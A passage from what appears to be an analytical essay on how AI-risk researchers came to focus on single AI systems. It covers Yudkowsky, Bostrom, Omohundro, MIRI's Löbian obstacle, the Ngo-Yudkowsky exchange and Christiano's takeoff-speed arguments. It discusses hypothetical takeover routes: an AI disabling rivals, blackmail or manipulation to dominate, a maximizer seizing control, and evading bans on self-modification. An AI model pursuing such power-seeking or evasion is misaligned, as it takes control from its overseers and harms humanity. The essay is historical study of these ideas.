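Other writers used "singleton" to mean a machine. Yudkowsky had already written of a "singleton AI" in 2001, and the online text *BOOK DRAFT: 'Ethics and Superintelligence'* defines the singleton as "a singular superintelligence" whose goal system somebody must design. Readers who understand the word this way can misread Bostrom's reasons for expecting a unified world order as reasons for expecting one AI.

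### When being first is enough

Yudkowsky's fullest account of why the first AI might matter most is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. He began with speed, comparing a self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, each splitting atom causes, on average, *k* further splits. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows by itself if *k* is above 1.

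Suppose, similarly, that each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to *k* more. If *k* is 0.9994, one improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*), or about 1,700, improvements before the process stops, but if *k* is 1.0006, the process never stops. A tiny change in the AI could therefore end a long period of slow progress and start runaway growth, and observers might see little warning.

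If the first AI across some such threshold decides the future, Yudkowsky argued, its design is what matters. This requires two assumptions. An unfriendly AI that gets there first must be able to wipe out humanity, and a friendly one must be able to stop hostile AIs from arising or from doing harm. He called this a first-mover effect and described several ways in which it could come about:

- Self-improvement reaches superintelligence within weeks, and projects are so few that no rival gets started in time.
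- Two AIs run almost level, but one solves protein folding three days earlier and has nanotechnology six hours earlier. It uses those hours to disable its rival.
- The first AI to absorb the internet keeps others from doing so. It then holds back other projects by economic domination, blackmail or manipulation.

The scenario with few projects is the only one in which an AI wins by improving itself too fast for anyone to follow. In the nanotechnology race, the rivals are almost equally capable, so the winner doesn't need a large lead in intelligence, though events still move quickly. The internet scenario has no obvious timetable. An AI that controls a unique resource could take years to suppress its competitors. Yudkowsky's argument for caring about the first AI therefore covered more cases than the fast takeoff he forecast, even though the chapter dwells on that forecast.

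He also had a practical reason. He distinguished strategies that need everyone to cooperate, strategies that need a majority, and local strategies that need only enough talent, will and money in one place. A single defector can defeat a plan that needs everyone, and majorities take decades to build. He thought a local strategy was more plausible. It would depend on a first-mover effect, which would let one good project protect the rest of the world.

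MIRI's small size and lack of political influence might have been a reason to believe in a first-mover effect as well as a reason to act on it. A small group of technically gifted people could save humanity if the first AI decided everything, but could do very little if the outcome depended on treaties and markets. Nothing in the chapter proves that this affected Yudkowsky's judgment, but anyone in his position would have been tempted to believe in the effect.

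### How Bostrom got from speed to dominance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom connected the points he had left separate in 2003. He began with how fast an AI improves, which he defined as optimization power divided by recalcitrance, or d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*. Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving it, and *R* is how hard it is to improve. At first, people supply most of the effort. After a point he called the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, so *O* rises as *I* rises.

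If *O* is proportional to *I* and *R* stays constant, *I* grows exponentially. If *R* is also inversely proportional to *I*, then d*I*/d*t* is proportional to *I*², and *I* grows faster than exponentially, as in the earlier 1/*s* example. Bostrom thought a takeoff, if one came, would probably be explosive.

Bostrom then compared the length of a takeoff with the gap between the leading project and the next. In past races for important technology, the gap had usually been between a few months and a few years. It was four years for the atomic bomb and four months for satellites, where the Soviet Union led. He expected surveillance and faster communication to shorten these gaps but not close them. One team will have better staff or luckier ideas, and a rival that has chosen a worse method may need many months to switch, even if it can see exactly what the leader is doing.

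A takeoff lasting days or weeks would almost certainly end before the next project's takeoff began. If a takeoff lasted decades, several projects would probably be taking off at once. Either outcome would be possible with a takeoff of months or a few years.

Bostrom pointed out that even with several projects under way, one might finish far ahead of the others. In his example, a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and its nearest rival is six months behind. Both are in the middle of a takeoff for half a year, but the leader becomes superintelligent in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought those three months would be enough for the leader to disable the rival and take permanent control.

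More generally, let *T* be the length of the whole takeoff, *c* the part before the crossover, and *L* the lead. The leader finishes at time *T*, and the rival reaches the crossover at time *L* + *c*. So the leader finishes before the rival's crossover if *T* − *c* < *L*. This condition depends only on the lead and the length of the final phase, after the crossover. In a ten-year takeoff, a leader with a six-month lead would still win if the final phase took three months.

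On this reasoning, the argument depends on a fast finish, though the takeoff could look gradual for years beforehand. It also depends on the lead lasting through those years. Kokotajlo's later mistake with the two cars is relevant because a lead in time shrinks if both projects speed up by using the same public ideas. They would have plenty of time to do so in a ten-year version of Bostrom's example, which lasts only twelve months.

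A group with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it didn't conquer the world. Bostrom gave several reasons why people in that position might hold back. Most people want more resources only up to a point, and few would bet everything they own on a coin toss that might double it. Organizations also have internal disagreements and are unsure what would happen if they tried to take over.

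An AI might have none of these inhibitions. If its utility is proportional to the resources it controls, it would accept a 49% chance of losing everything for a 51% chance of doubling them, because the expected value is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 times what it has now. Takeoff gives the leading AI the opportunity to dominate, and a maximizer would be likely to take it. The argument in *Superintelligence*, probably the most influential book in the tradition, draws on both of these beliefs, which the rival explanations treat as competitors. It depends more on takeoff, because a leading project run by ambitious people could seize control even without a maximizer, while a maximizer without a lead would be one power among many.

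Bostrom also wrote a chapter on multipolar outcomes, where he discussed wages in an economy full of digital workers, populations of copied minds, whether AIs could enforce treaties with one another, and the possibility that a singleton would emerge later anyway. Once he set aside the assumption of a single winner, he turned to economics and institutions, as the takeoff explanation predicts. This is better evidence than any statement about motives because it shows the same author working under both assumptions.

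### One agent as a working simplification

In the same year, MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote the institute's technical agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They asked how to build "an agent that will reliably pursue the goals it is given", how to specify good goals for it, and how to make it cooperate with programmers who need to correct it. Each question is about one agent, but they didn't argue that only one would exist.

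They chose these problems mostly for research reasons. They wanted problems that were concrete enough for immediate progress, that few others were working on, and that people could not safely leave to an early AI. They used the intelligence explosion to explain why an AI must be able to reason about successors smarter than itself. If a system becomes superintelligent by improving itself, the result depends on how well the initial version did that reasoning.

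Beliefs about takeoff therefore explain only part of the agenda. A mathematician who expected many competing AIs could still reasonably work on how to specify one agent's goals, but would have less reason to put self-improvement near the centre of the agenda.

| Text | What the author studies | Short quotation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | The first ultraintelligent machine | "the last invention that man need ever make" | Takeoff, without a claim that there will be only one machine |
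| Yudkowsky (2001) | One self-improving AI | "the dynamics of recursive self-enhancement" | Takeoff, with stakes and engineering caution |
| Bostrom (2003) | The first superintelligence | "Quite possibly, it would be unrivalled" | Superior ability; speed comes up separately |
| Yudkowsky (2004) | One AI from one project | "before anyone else throws something together" | None given; takeoff in the background |
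| Bostrom (2006) | A unified world order | "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" | Coordination and a historical trend |
| Yudkowsky (2008) | The first AI past a threshold | "extremely fast" | Takeoff, and first-mover effects that may not need it |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) | AI systems, including clans of copies | "fairly rapidly" | Takeoff for urgency; shared goals for treating copies as one |
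| Bostrom (2014) | The leading project and its AI | "decisive strategic advantage" | Takeoff compared with the lead; utility theory for how the AI would use it |
| Soares and Fallenstein (2014) | One agent | "reliably pursue the goals it is given" | Tractability and neglect; self-improvement for some problems |

### How far to trust an author's reasons

Takeoff is a reason for taking one AI as the unit of analysis in four of the nine texts, and it is in the background of others. This count supports the takeoff explanation, but the texts aren't independent. Bostrom cited *Creating Friendly AI* in 2003 and edited the book containing Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. The 2012 and 2014 texts came from MIRI and Bostrom. Most of the table could therefore reflect one argument that a few friends found convincing.

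The near-absence of utility theory from the stated reasons is limited evidence against its influence, because people give reasons for claims they expect readers to dispute. Yudkowsky and Bostrom knew that many readers would doubt an intelligence explosion, so they argued for it at length. If they had always thought of a powerful AI as a single agent with goals, they would have felt no need to defend that idea, and it could have shaped their work without appearing among their reasons. The texts rule out the explanation that they consciously reasoned from maximizers to a lone AI, but the maximizer framing could still have determined which questions occurred to them.

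In 2004 Yudkowsky recalled that at sixteen he had thought it enough to create a powerful self-improving process and "wave it cheerily on its way". He was twenty before he admitted that its goals were a problem. If he remembered correctly, he believed in self-improving AI before he worried about making it safe, so he can't have invented the belief to justify the worry.

The focus on one system may also have had a simpler cause, which is that Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to build one. "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) describes a project that finds the money and the people, solves the technical problems and sets a superintelligence in motion. The Singularity Institute intended to be that project. Someone who plans to build an AI will study its design, whatever they think rival projects are doing. The belief in a fast, local takeoff may then explain why the plan seemed worthwhile without being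 the only reason for the focus on one system.

The two passages about worlds with many AIs are more informative than the count. In them, Bostrom turned to wages, treaties and institutions, while Yudkowsky asked for safer individual AIs. Judging from these texts, the forecast of a single winner seems to have determined what Bostrom studied, but Yudkowsky would probably have kept designing one AI at a time even without it.

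## Was the picture of AI as a utility maximizer derived from the intelligence explosion, or the reverse?

The takeoff explanation and the utility-theory explanation compete only if people could expect runaway growth without picturing AI as a utility maximizer, or the reverse. Some early arguments derive one belief from the other. If those arguments work, anyone who accepted either belief would soon have held both, and it would be hard to tell which one led researchers to study single systems.

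### How self-improvement could produce a maximizer

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was trying to build self-improving AI, made the best-known argument of this kind. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he claimed that self-improving systems converge on one architecture, which comes from John von Neumann's work on economics. He argued that an AI that started as a neural network or a theorem prover would still end up behaving as if it maximized expected utility.

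Von Neumann had started from axioms, conditions that he thought any rational agent would meet. In a talk that autumn, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro conceded that an AI with a complicated history has no particular reason to obey a list of axioms. He argued instead that an agent that breaks them has "vulnerabilities", meaning ways of using up resources for no benefit by its own standards.

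One such vulnerability is the money pump. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and meets a trader who has B and C.

1. The AI gives up A and a dollar for C.
2. It gives up C and a dollar for B.
3. It gives up B and a dollar for A.

The AI now has A again and is three dollars poorer. If it started with $300, it would lose everything after a hundred rounds. No utility function fits these preferences, because U(A) would have to be higher than U(B), U(B) higher than U(C), and U(C) higher than U(A). If the AI reverses its preference between A and C, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C fit, and it turns down the trader's first offer.

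Inconsistent beliefs cost money too. An AI that assigns a 60% chance to rain and a 60% chance to no rain will pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one worth a dollar if it rains and one worth a dollar if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and gets back a dollar whatever the weather. According to the theorem Omohundro relied on, an agent with neither vulnerability must act as if it maximizes expected utility.

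Self-improvement matters because it lets an AI repair these faults before anyone exploits them. Omohundro remembered a bird that mistook its reflection in his car's bumper for a rival and attacked it for hours every day for a month. Evolution would remove that habit only if birds lived among shiny bumpers for generations. An AI that can inspect and rewrite its own code could look for such faults in advance and would have a reason to do so.

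### What the repair argument leaves open

The argument applies only to an AI that already has goals, because a system with no preferences loses nothing by its own standards when a trader takes its money. Omohundro assumed that an AI would have goals. In a March 2008 talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it.

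Omohundro also added the condition that the repair should not be too expensive. If fixing the cycle takes $50 of computing and the AI expects to meet the trader for only sixteen rounds, it does better to accept the $48 loss. It could also keep its cyclic preferences and adopt a rule against buying back anything it has given up, which would limit its loss to $2. Even an AI that does repair the cycle could reverse any one of the three preferences, and each choice gives a different ranking. So the argument might show that an AI will have a utility function but very little about which one.

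None of this requires an intelligence explosion, since an AI that revised its preferences once a decade, and never got better at designing AIs, could still make itself consistent. Omohundro also described a pressure toward consistency that applies even to systems that can't modify themselves, which is that competitors have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take its money. He thought this pressure was less thorough, because rivals can exploit only the faults they have found. But it would be strongest in a market with many competitors, which is the opposite of a local takeoff. The version of the argument that Bales examines, and credits to Omohundro and Yudkowsky, starts from AIs that are good at a wide range of cognitive tasks, however they became so.

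The dates also count against this derivation. In 2001 Yudkowsky described an AI that gives each option a numerical desirability, and in 2004 he wrote of an "expected utility maximizer". Omohundro's argument came later, so Yudkowsky can't have got the picture from it, though it gave him and others a better reason to keep it.

The forecast probably affected which designs people thought worth discussing. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a 2012 chapter, covers only AIs whose utility function assigns value to states of the world. It sets aside the reinforcement learners of the time, partly because such an agent has no model of itself and so may be unable to protect or improve its hardware. A design that could not become superintelligent would have had little relevance to the chapter's subject.

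### Would a maximizer want to improve itself?

Omohundro also argued in the opposite direction, telling the 2007 audience that any system that acts rationally will want to improve itself, and that his conclusions therefore applied to all AIs.

Suppose an AI that makes paperclips can stop for a week to rewrite its code, and will then make 10% more clips every week. If it has eleven weeks left, it breaks even, because ten weeks at the new rate produce as many clips as eleven at the old one. If it has ten years left, it ends up with nearly 10% more clips than if it hadn't stopped. Almost any long-term goal gives an AI the same reason to improve itself, even if it doesn't value intelligence for its own sake. Omohundro thought that attempts to forbid self-modification would fail because a capable AI would treat the ban as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do the forbidden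 work.

An AI's wish to improve itself doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. If the first rewrite makes the AI 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, with each gain half the last, it will never be more than about 21% better than it was at the start. An explosion requires returns that hold up as the easy improvements run out, and utility theory has no bearing on whether they will. A *local* explosion also requires that rivals can't copy the improvements or make similar ones.

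Not every capable mind seems to want to improve itself. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's forecast, points out that he used people's desire to improve themselves as evidence but left out the people who lack it. Many people turn down high-powered careers, and the Puritan minister John Cotton thought that learning made people fitter to serve Satan. Omohundro believed that people are poor maximizers, so he could dismiss these counterexamples, but then the people who do want to improve themselves aren't much evidence about maximizers either.

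Another objection is that a maximizer might have good reason not to improve itself. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself should fear more capable systems for the same reasons people should, even if they are improved versions of itself. If the new version has slightly different goals, it may pursue them at the old version's expense. Omohundro had recognized this danger and expected AIs to study themselves carefully before changing anything. Salib concludes that self-improvement is less likely than people generally assume. If he is right, the maximizer framing counts somewhat against an intelligence explosion, because an AI with no goals to protect would not have this reason to avoid self-improvement.

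People can supply the motive for improving AI in any case. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several ways developers have already used AI to improve AI, including finding better optimization algorithms for training and a more efficient way to multiply matrices. The AI that found the matrix method didn't plan to become more intelligent; its developers wanted a faster method. A company could automate much more of its research because its developers want the results, even if the AI has no such plan.

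### Can an AI trust its successor?

Salib's objection would be much weaker if an AI could prove that its successor would keep its goals. MIRI researchers worked on this problem for years, trying to find out which properties "tile", meaning that an agent with the property will build only successors that have it too.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it wants to hand over to a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's proofs beforehand, because if it could, it wouldn't need a smarter successor. Instead, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. If both agents use the same logic, the first must prove that its own logic is reliable. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, rules this out for any consistent system strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic. The agent can prove this about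 a successor that uses a weaker logic, but then each generation can prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013.

An agent that trusts its future selves without a reason has a different problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of puzzles about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes how such an agent can put off a task forever because it is always confident that a later self will do it.

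MIRI said that its motive was the intelligence explosion, for example in its 2014 agenda. In the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares again started from agents that improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence.

One objection is that the problem has nothing to do with sudden growth. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes the same difficulty for an agent that wants general permission to delegate to a second agent and for a machine that considers rewriting its own code, and neither case specifies how fast anything happens. *Embedded Agency* applies the idea to ordinary planning, in which someone plans to a certain level of detail and trusts their future self with the rest.

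The objection is right about the mathematics, but it seems weaker as an account of why anyone made the problem a priority. Suppose each rewrite has a 1% chance of damaging an AI's goals. After a hundred unchecked rewrites, the chance that the goals have survived is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If engineers test every version and catch nine faults in ten, the chance rises to about 90%. They could do this if the rewrites took fifty years, but probably not if they took two weeks. A proof matters most when there is no time to test, so a belief in fast takeoff gave MIRI a reason to want one.

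Even a perfect proof that a system's goals survive self-improvement might not be enough, whether takeoff is fast or slow. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) includes a result in which a system's goals never change, but its true performance falls because it is optimizing an imperfect measure of what its makers want.

This research is also strong evidence that the forecast of an intelligence explosion was separable from the picture of AI as a utility maximizer. As of 2019, according to *Embedded Agency*, the results covered only limited kinds of decision-making, such as that of satisficers, which accept any option above a set threshold. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch basic results for agents that maximize expected utility, building on Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. So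 for about a decade, the part of MIRI's mathematics most closely tied to the intelligence explosion was largely about agents that were not maximizers.

### Four combinations

Each belief can be paired with the other or with its denial, and all four combinations make sense.

| | Local explosion | Distributed growth |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximizers** | Bostrom's leading project, whose AI takes control because that serves its goal | Hanson's economy of competing brain emulations |
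| **No maximizers** | One laboratory's automated research tools, which its staff direct | Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services |

Hanson forecast fast but distributed growth driven by brain emulations, which are software copies of people. He analysed them with ordinary economics, in which agents pursue their own interests and competition holds down wages. Emulations would be maximizers only in the economist's loose sense, since they would keep human inconsistencies. Strict maximizers could also share a market. If a thousand paperclip-making AIs had roughly equal ability and each had its own utility function, one need not outgrow the rest.

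A local explosion could happen without a maximizer. Suppose a laboratory automates its research with a large set of tools. One proposes experiments, another writes code, another checks results, and none has goals that last beyond its task. If the laboratory keeps its discoveries secret and the returns are high enough, it could outgrow the rest of the world. Everyone else would have to worry about what its directors wanted. A safety researcher would have a strong reason to study a single project, but much less reason to study the goals of a single AI.

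In his 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler expected people to develop AI as many separate services, each with a bounded task, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. Different systems would translate documents, design chips and train models, and some would develop new services. Together, the systems could do anything a general superintelligence could. He accepted that automated research might make AI improve at an accelerating rate, but he expected a whole field of technology to improve, as it does now, with no single agent improving itself. He thought people could still build agents with long-term goals, but wouldn't need to in order to get the benefits of very capable AI.

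Drexler's report belongs under distributed growth because he pictured services spread across many developers and users. His model doesn't require that, since one company could own all the best services, and his world would then look much like the laboratory example. His main disagreement with Yudkowsky was about agents, and he could have been right about them even if he was wrong about who would own the technology.

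Omohundro, who did the most to connect self-improvement with utility functions, held the maximizer framing but also thought about multiple AIs and the institutions around them. In the Summit talk, he considered how a weak AI might survive next to a strong one. The weak AI could scramble its energy supply so that only it could undo the scrambling, and throw away the key if attacked, which would give the strong AI a reason to trade instead. He also thought that AIs would want something like constitutional protection for their property. In the abstract of his 2007 paper, he wrote that people could influence the outcome through the social context AIs operate in as well as through the design of the first ones.

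### Ngo and Yudkowsky on the two abstractions

Two logically independent beliefs can still come from the same habit of thought. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, suspected this of Yudkowsky. In 2021, MIRI published their written conversation, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains*, as part of a series that also included Yudkowsky's exchanges with Christiano.

Ngo thought that Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on recursive self-improvement when he argued with Hanson in 2008, and was now relying too heavily on consequentialism. By consequentialism, Ngo and Yudkowsky meant choosing actions for the outcomes they lead to, a looser idea than maximizing expected utility. Ngo said that recursive self-improvement and consequentialism are both powerful abstractions, but that the real world is messier. Deep learning had produced impressive AI without recursive self-improvement,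 so he thought consequentialism might also matter less than Yudkowsky expected.

Yudkowsky agreed that deep learning had surprised him. In 2008 few people expected that someone could make progress on a problem by using 10,000 specialized chips. But he denied that this showed anything wrong with the abstraction. A start-up may have a sound plan for serving a million users and fail before then because it can't hire enough programmers. He said he had always meant recursive self-improvement to explain how AI would go much further once it was capable enough, not how it would reach human level. He still expected any sufficiently smart AI that escaped control to foom.

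Ngo replied that a forecast also assumes that nothing else will make the abstraction irrelevant. If that assumption is false, an argument that is correct about its own subject is still wrong about the future. Yudkowsky accepted this and added that people should state the assumption explicitly. I think Ngo's position is stronger on forecasting, because someone who used the 2008 argument to predict the next decade of AI would have focused on the wrong things, even if the argument itself was sound.

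They made less progress on utility theory. Ngo wanted examples of successful advance predictions from the theory, as he would expect from a deep theory. Yudkowsky offered mundane ones: people want some things more than others, and if a regulation stops them from making money in one way, they look for another. He also said that we have only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and human beings, so any theory has to rely largely on facts people already know. Ngo thought this made it too easy to overrate a theory that fits those facts neatly. He remained unsure whether expected utility was a deep theory or a shallow one.

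Yudkowsky also complained that Ngo mistook recursive self-improvement for the centre of Yudkowsky's thinking. He said he had argued about it at length only because other people got stuck there. He gave this account thirteen years after the debate with Hanson, and it is convenient for him. Even so, it makes the frequency of takeoff in his early writing weaker evidence of how much takeoff influenced his choice of research.

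### One source for both ideas?

When asked, Yudkowsky said he saw little connection between the intelligence explosion and the picture of AI as a utility maximizer, except that both belong to "the connected fabric of a coherent worldview about cognition". His answer fits the two ideas having a common source better than it fits either one being derived from the other. The most likely source is the idea of intelligence as a general ability to steer the world towards goals. Something with enough of that ability could improve its own design, and if it steers consistently, its choices look like those of a utility maximizer.

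Omohundro's (2008) argument has the same structure. In the abstract of *The basic AI drives*, he began with systems that seek goals, argued that they will be driven to improve themselves, and only then argued that they will represent their goals as utility functions. Both conclusions depend on the assumption that the systems seek goals. Utility maximization and the intelligence explosion are also linked through Good, who in 1952 recommended maximizing expected utility as the rule for rational decisions, thirteen years before his paper on the intelligence explosion.

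If the maximizer framing came from the forecast of an intelligence explosion, someone who revised the forecast should have become less sure of the framing. Deep learning made Yudkowsky revise his view of how AI would become powerful, but he seems to have remained just as confident in consequentialism. This is only weak evidence that the two ideas had a common source, because he gave up only part of the forecast and still expected foom at the end. He was using both ideas by 2001, which also suggests a common source.

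The idea of intelligence as steering may explain why self-improvement and utility functions so often appeared together, but it doesn't explain why Yudkowsky expected one project to win and Hanson didn't. Hanson also thought of advanced AIs as agents with goals and, as an economist, was familiar with utility functions. He differed from Yudkowsky about how much innovation comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones, and about how easily rivals can copy it.

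## How did the expectation of gradual AI progress spread between 2018 and 2021?

Hanson's belief that AI would progress through many small advances gained an influential defender in February 2018, when Christiano published *Takeoff speeds*. Hanson thought most people could leave AI risk alone for the time being, but Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI and considered it urgent, so safety researchers could accept his view of takeoff without giving up their work.

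Several other writers questioned sudden takeoff over the next three years, and by 2020 some people said the whole argument for AI risk had changed. There is much less evidence about how many researchers had changed their minds.

### What counts as slow

Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. This test is harder to pass than it sounds. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), compared with roughly 3% now. The four-year doubling also has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise every takeoff would pass, because output at least doubles over any four years that include a one-year doubling, unless it falls during the other three.

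Christiano expected several years of economic growth at about six times today's rate before the most dramatic changes. He thought AI that could produce 50% annual growth would come before AI that could produce 100%, probably by years rather than months or decades.

Christiano wrote in a short companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, that he and his opponents disagreed mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful general AI. He pictured it arriving in a world that weaker AI systems had already transformed. He thought his opponents pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that one project was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

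This difference matters a great deal for the single-system focus, because what one AI can do depends on what else exists when it arrives. Christiano thought an AI well short of the final one would almost certainly have been able to dominate the world of 2018. But in his scenario, rivals would already have systems nearly as good by the time it arrived, so it could not dominate.

A weakness of the test is that it measures the economy rather than AI. Laws and slow institutions might keep very capable AI out of most work until the end, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later argued about whether they would.

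### Why a worse version usually comes first

Christiano's basic argument was that "it's easier to build a crappier version of something" and that a slightly worse general AI would have almost as large an effect as a slightly better one. If both are true, most of the upheaval comes before the best system arrives. He thought this reasoning had an excellent historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

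He also put the argument in terms of money. Suppose a project can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could probably have raised half as much to train one that would transform the world, and made enormous profits for six months. The stronger AI would come as a surprise only if investors had overlooked this opportunity.

He thought the best argument for a jump was the comparison between people and chimpanzees. The two species have similar brains, but only people build power stations. If an AI just below human level were as little use as a chimp, AI would have almost no effect until one last small improvement made it transformative. Christiano replied that evolution didn't select chimps for usefulness. Being better at science would have done little to help a chimp leave offspring, so a small change to the brain could produce a huge gain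 in that ability. AI developers will aim to make AI useful from the start, so he expected its usefulness to rise more smoothly.

A commenter asked about the difference between an average person and von Neumann, whose brains were about the same size. Christiano thought his reply about chimps still applied, but less strongly, because evolution came closer to selecting people for technical ability. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo called that reply influential and criticized it, though writing the criticism moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

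Christiano answered the other arguments more briefly:

- **General AI might be a by-product of other work.** He expected people to see it coming and invest heavily.
- **AI may lack one crucial insight.** He thought this was uncommon in the history of technology and saw no reason to expect it of AI.
- **AI might improve suddenly once it can learn anything.** He thought designers would want this ability so much that they would accept slower or more expensive systems to get it. AI would therefore have it well before it was good enough to transform the world.
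- **Understanding might "click".** He didn't follow this argument and wasn't sure there was anything in it.
- **Powerful AI could spread much faster than today's AI.** Before that, he replied, there will be AI that takes an intermediate time to spread.
- **AI will improve itself.** An AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it.
- **Scaling up a trained model could produce a jump.** Somebody will train a slightly worse model first.

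Each of the last three replies involves an intermediate system, but none shows how long it would remain the best available. If an AI took two weeks to go from mediocre to great at improving itself, progress would be continuous, but the economy would have no time to double. Yudkowsky made this objection in 2021. Christiano's case therefore depends on the intermediate stages lasting for years, a judgment he based largely on how other technologies had developed.

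Byrnes criticised the same reasoning in *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, part of his 2025 defence of sudden takeoff. He argued that gradualists can't answer every easy improvement by saying that something else will limit progress, though they can say this of any one improvement, because something must actually be the bottleneck. He couldn't see what bottleneck would be slow to remove and hold AI below superintelligence for years, while still allowing AI that is impressive and clearly on the way there.

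Christiano argued for gradual takeoff but had doubts. He suspected that his list of arguments for fast takeoff was missing the best ones, and he published partly to draw them out. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave fast takeoff about one chance in three several years later. In a comment from around that time, he put it at about 30%, with 10–20% for the stranger and more abrupt world that Yudkowsky expected.

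In the same comment, Christiano said he had chosen the four-to-one ratio so that a fast takeoff would have no plausible historical precedent. Someone pointed out that AI Impacts had found two precedents, both from around the time people took up farming, in one reconstruction of world output. Christiano admitted the mistake but doubted the figures for that period were accurate.

### How often technology has jumped

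AI Impacts, the research group Grace led, spent years checking how often technology progresses in jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. To choose the trends, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, many from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora, and looked for measures with usable historical data, so the trends aren't a random sample.

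They measured each jump in years, following Grace's definition of a discontinuity. For example, if a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the invention arrived 95 years early. The researchers recorded jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years "large". They called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the new point a definite break.

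| Size of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 10 years, robust | 20 | 16 |
| At least 100 years, robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the fourteen large, robust jumps, because some events affected more than one measure. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. Chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight.

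These results can make a jump in AI look likely or unlikely, depending on how one frames the question. Nearly a third of the trends had a large, robust jump at some point, but on average a trend had only one per thousand years. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They also warned that the data probably contained many small errors.

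The choice of curve can matter even more. The *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against an exponential trend in ship size, it was about 400 years early. But warships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper until it reaches infinity at a fixed date, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Christiano expected AI to continue a hyperbolic trend in world output, so a change he considered continuous could look like an enormous jump to someone expecting steady exponential growth.

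Some of the jumps came from technologies that had been improving smoothly. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane was already about as fast as an ocean liner but couldn't fly far. Aeroplanes improved for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic speed record, because none could cross the Atlantic nonstop. In 1919 one did, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI could produce a similar jump if its research skills improved steadily but made little difference until it could complete a whole project unaided.

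In AI, the study found no jump of ten years or more in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none for AlexNet, the 2012 program that started the deep learning boom, though the trend before AlexNet covered only two years.

The study gives moderate support to Christiano's view that jumps are unusual. Some readers overestimated that support. One reader praised the study in 2020, reread it about two years later, and was surprised to have remembered it as finding that jumps hardly ever happen, except perhaps for nuclear weapons.

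### Had the case for AI risk changed?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, criticized the older picture of takeoff in a 2020 interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. He called it the "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI has little effect on the world until somebody builds one system with roughly human abilities in every area. Garfinkel thought AI would more likely gain abilities gradually and across many systems, so that people could learn from early faults. He still supported work on AI safety, but thought the classic arguments were weaker than many of their supporters believed.

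Recursive self-improvement might explain why a human-level AI would soon be far above human level, but not why the human-level AI would appear suddenly.

Adamczewski, who had also worked at FHI, argued in 2019 that the case for AI risk had already shifted. In his account, *Superintelligence* relied on a sudden jump in one system's abilities for its claims about decisive strategic advantage, the treacherous turn and the futility of trial and error. Christiano and Grace dropped the assumption of a jump but still saw misalignment as the source of danger. They worried that AIs used throughout the economy would gradually push human values aside. Other writers worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value, none of which depends much on a jump.

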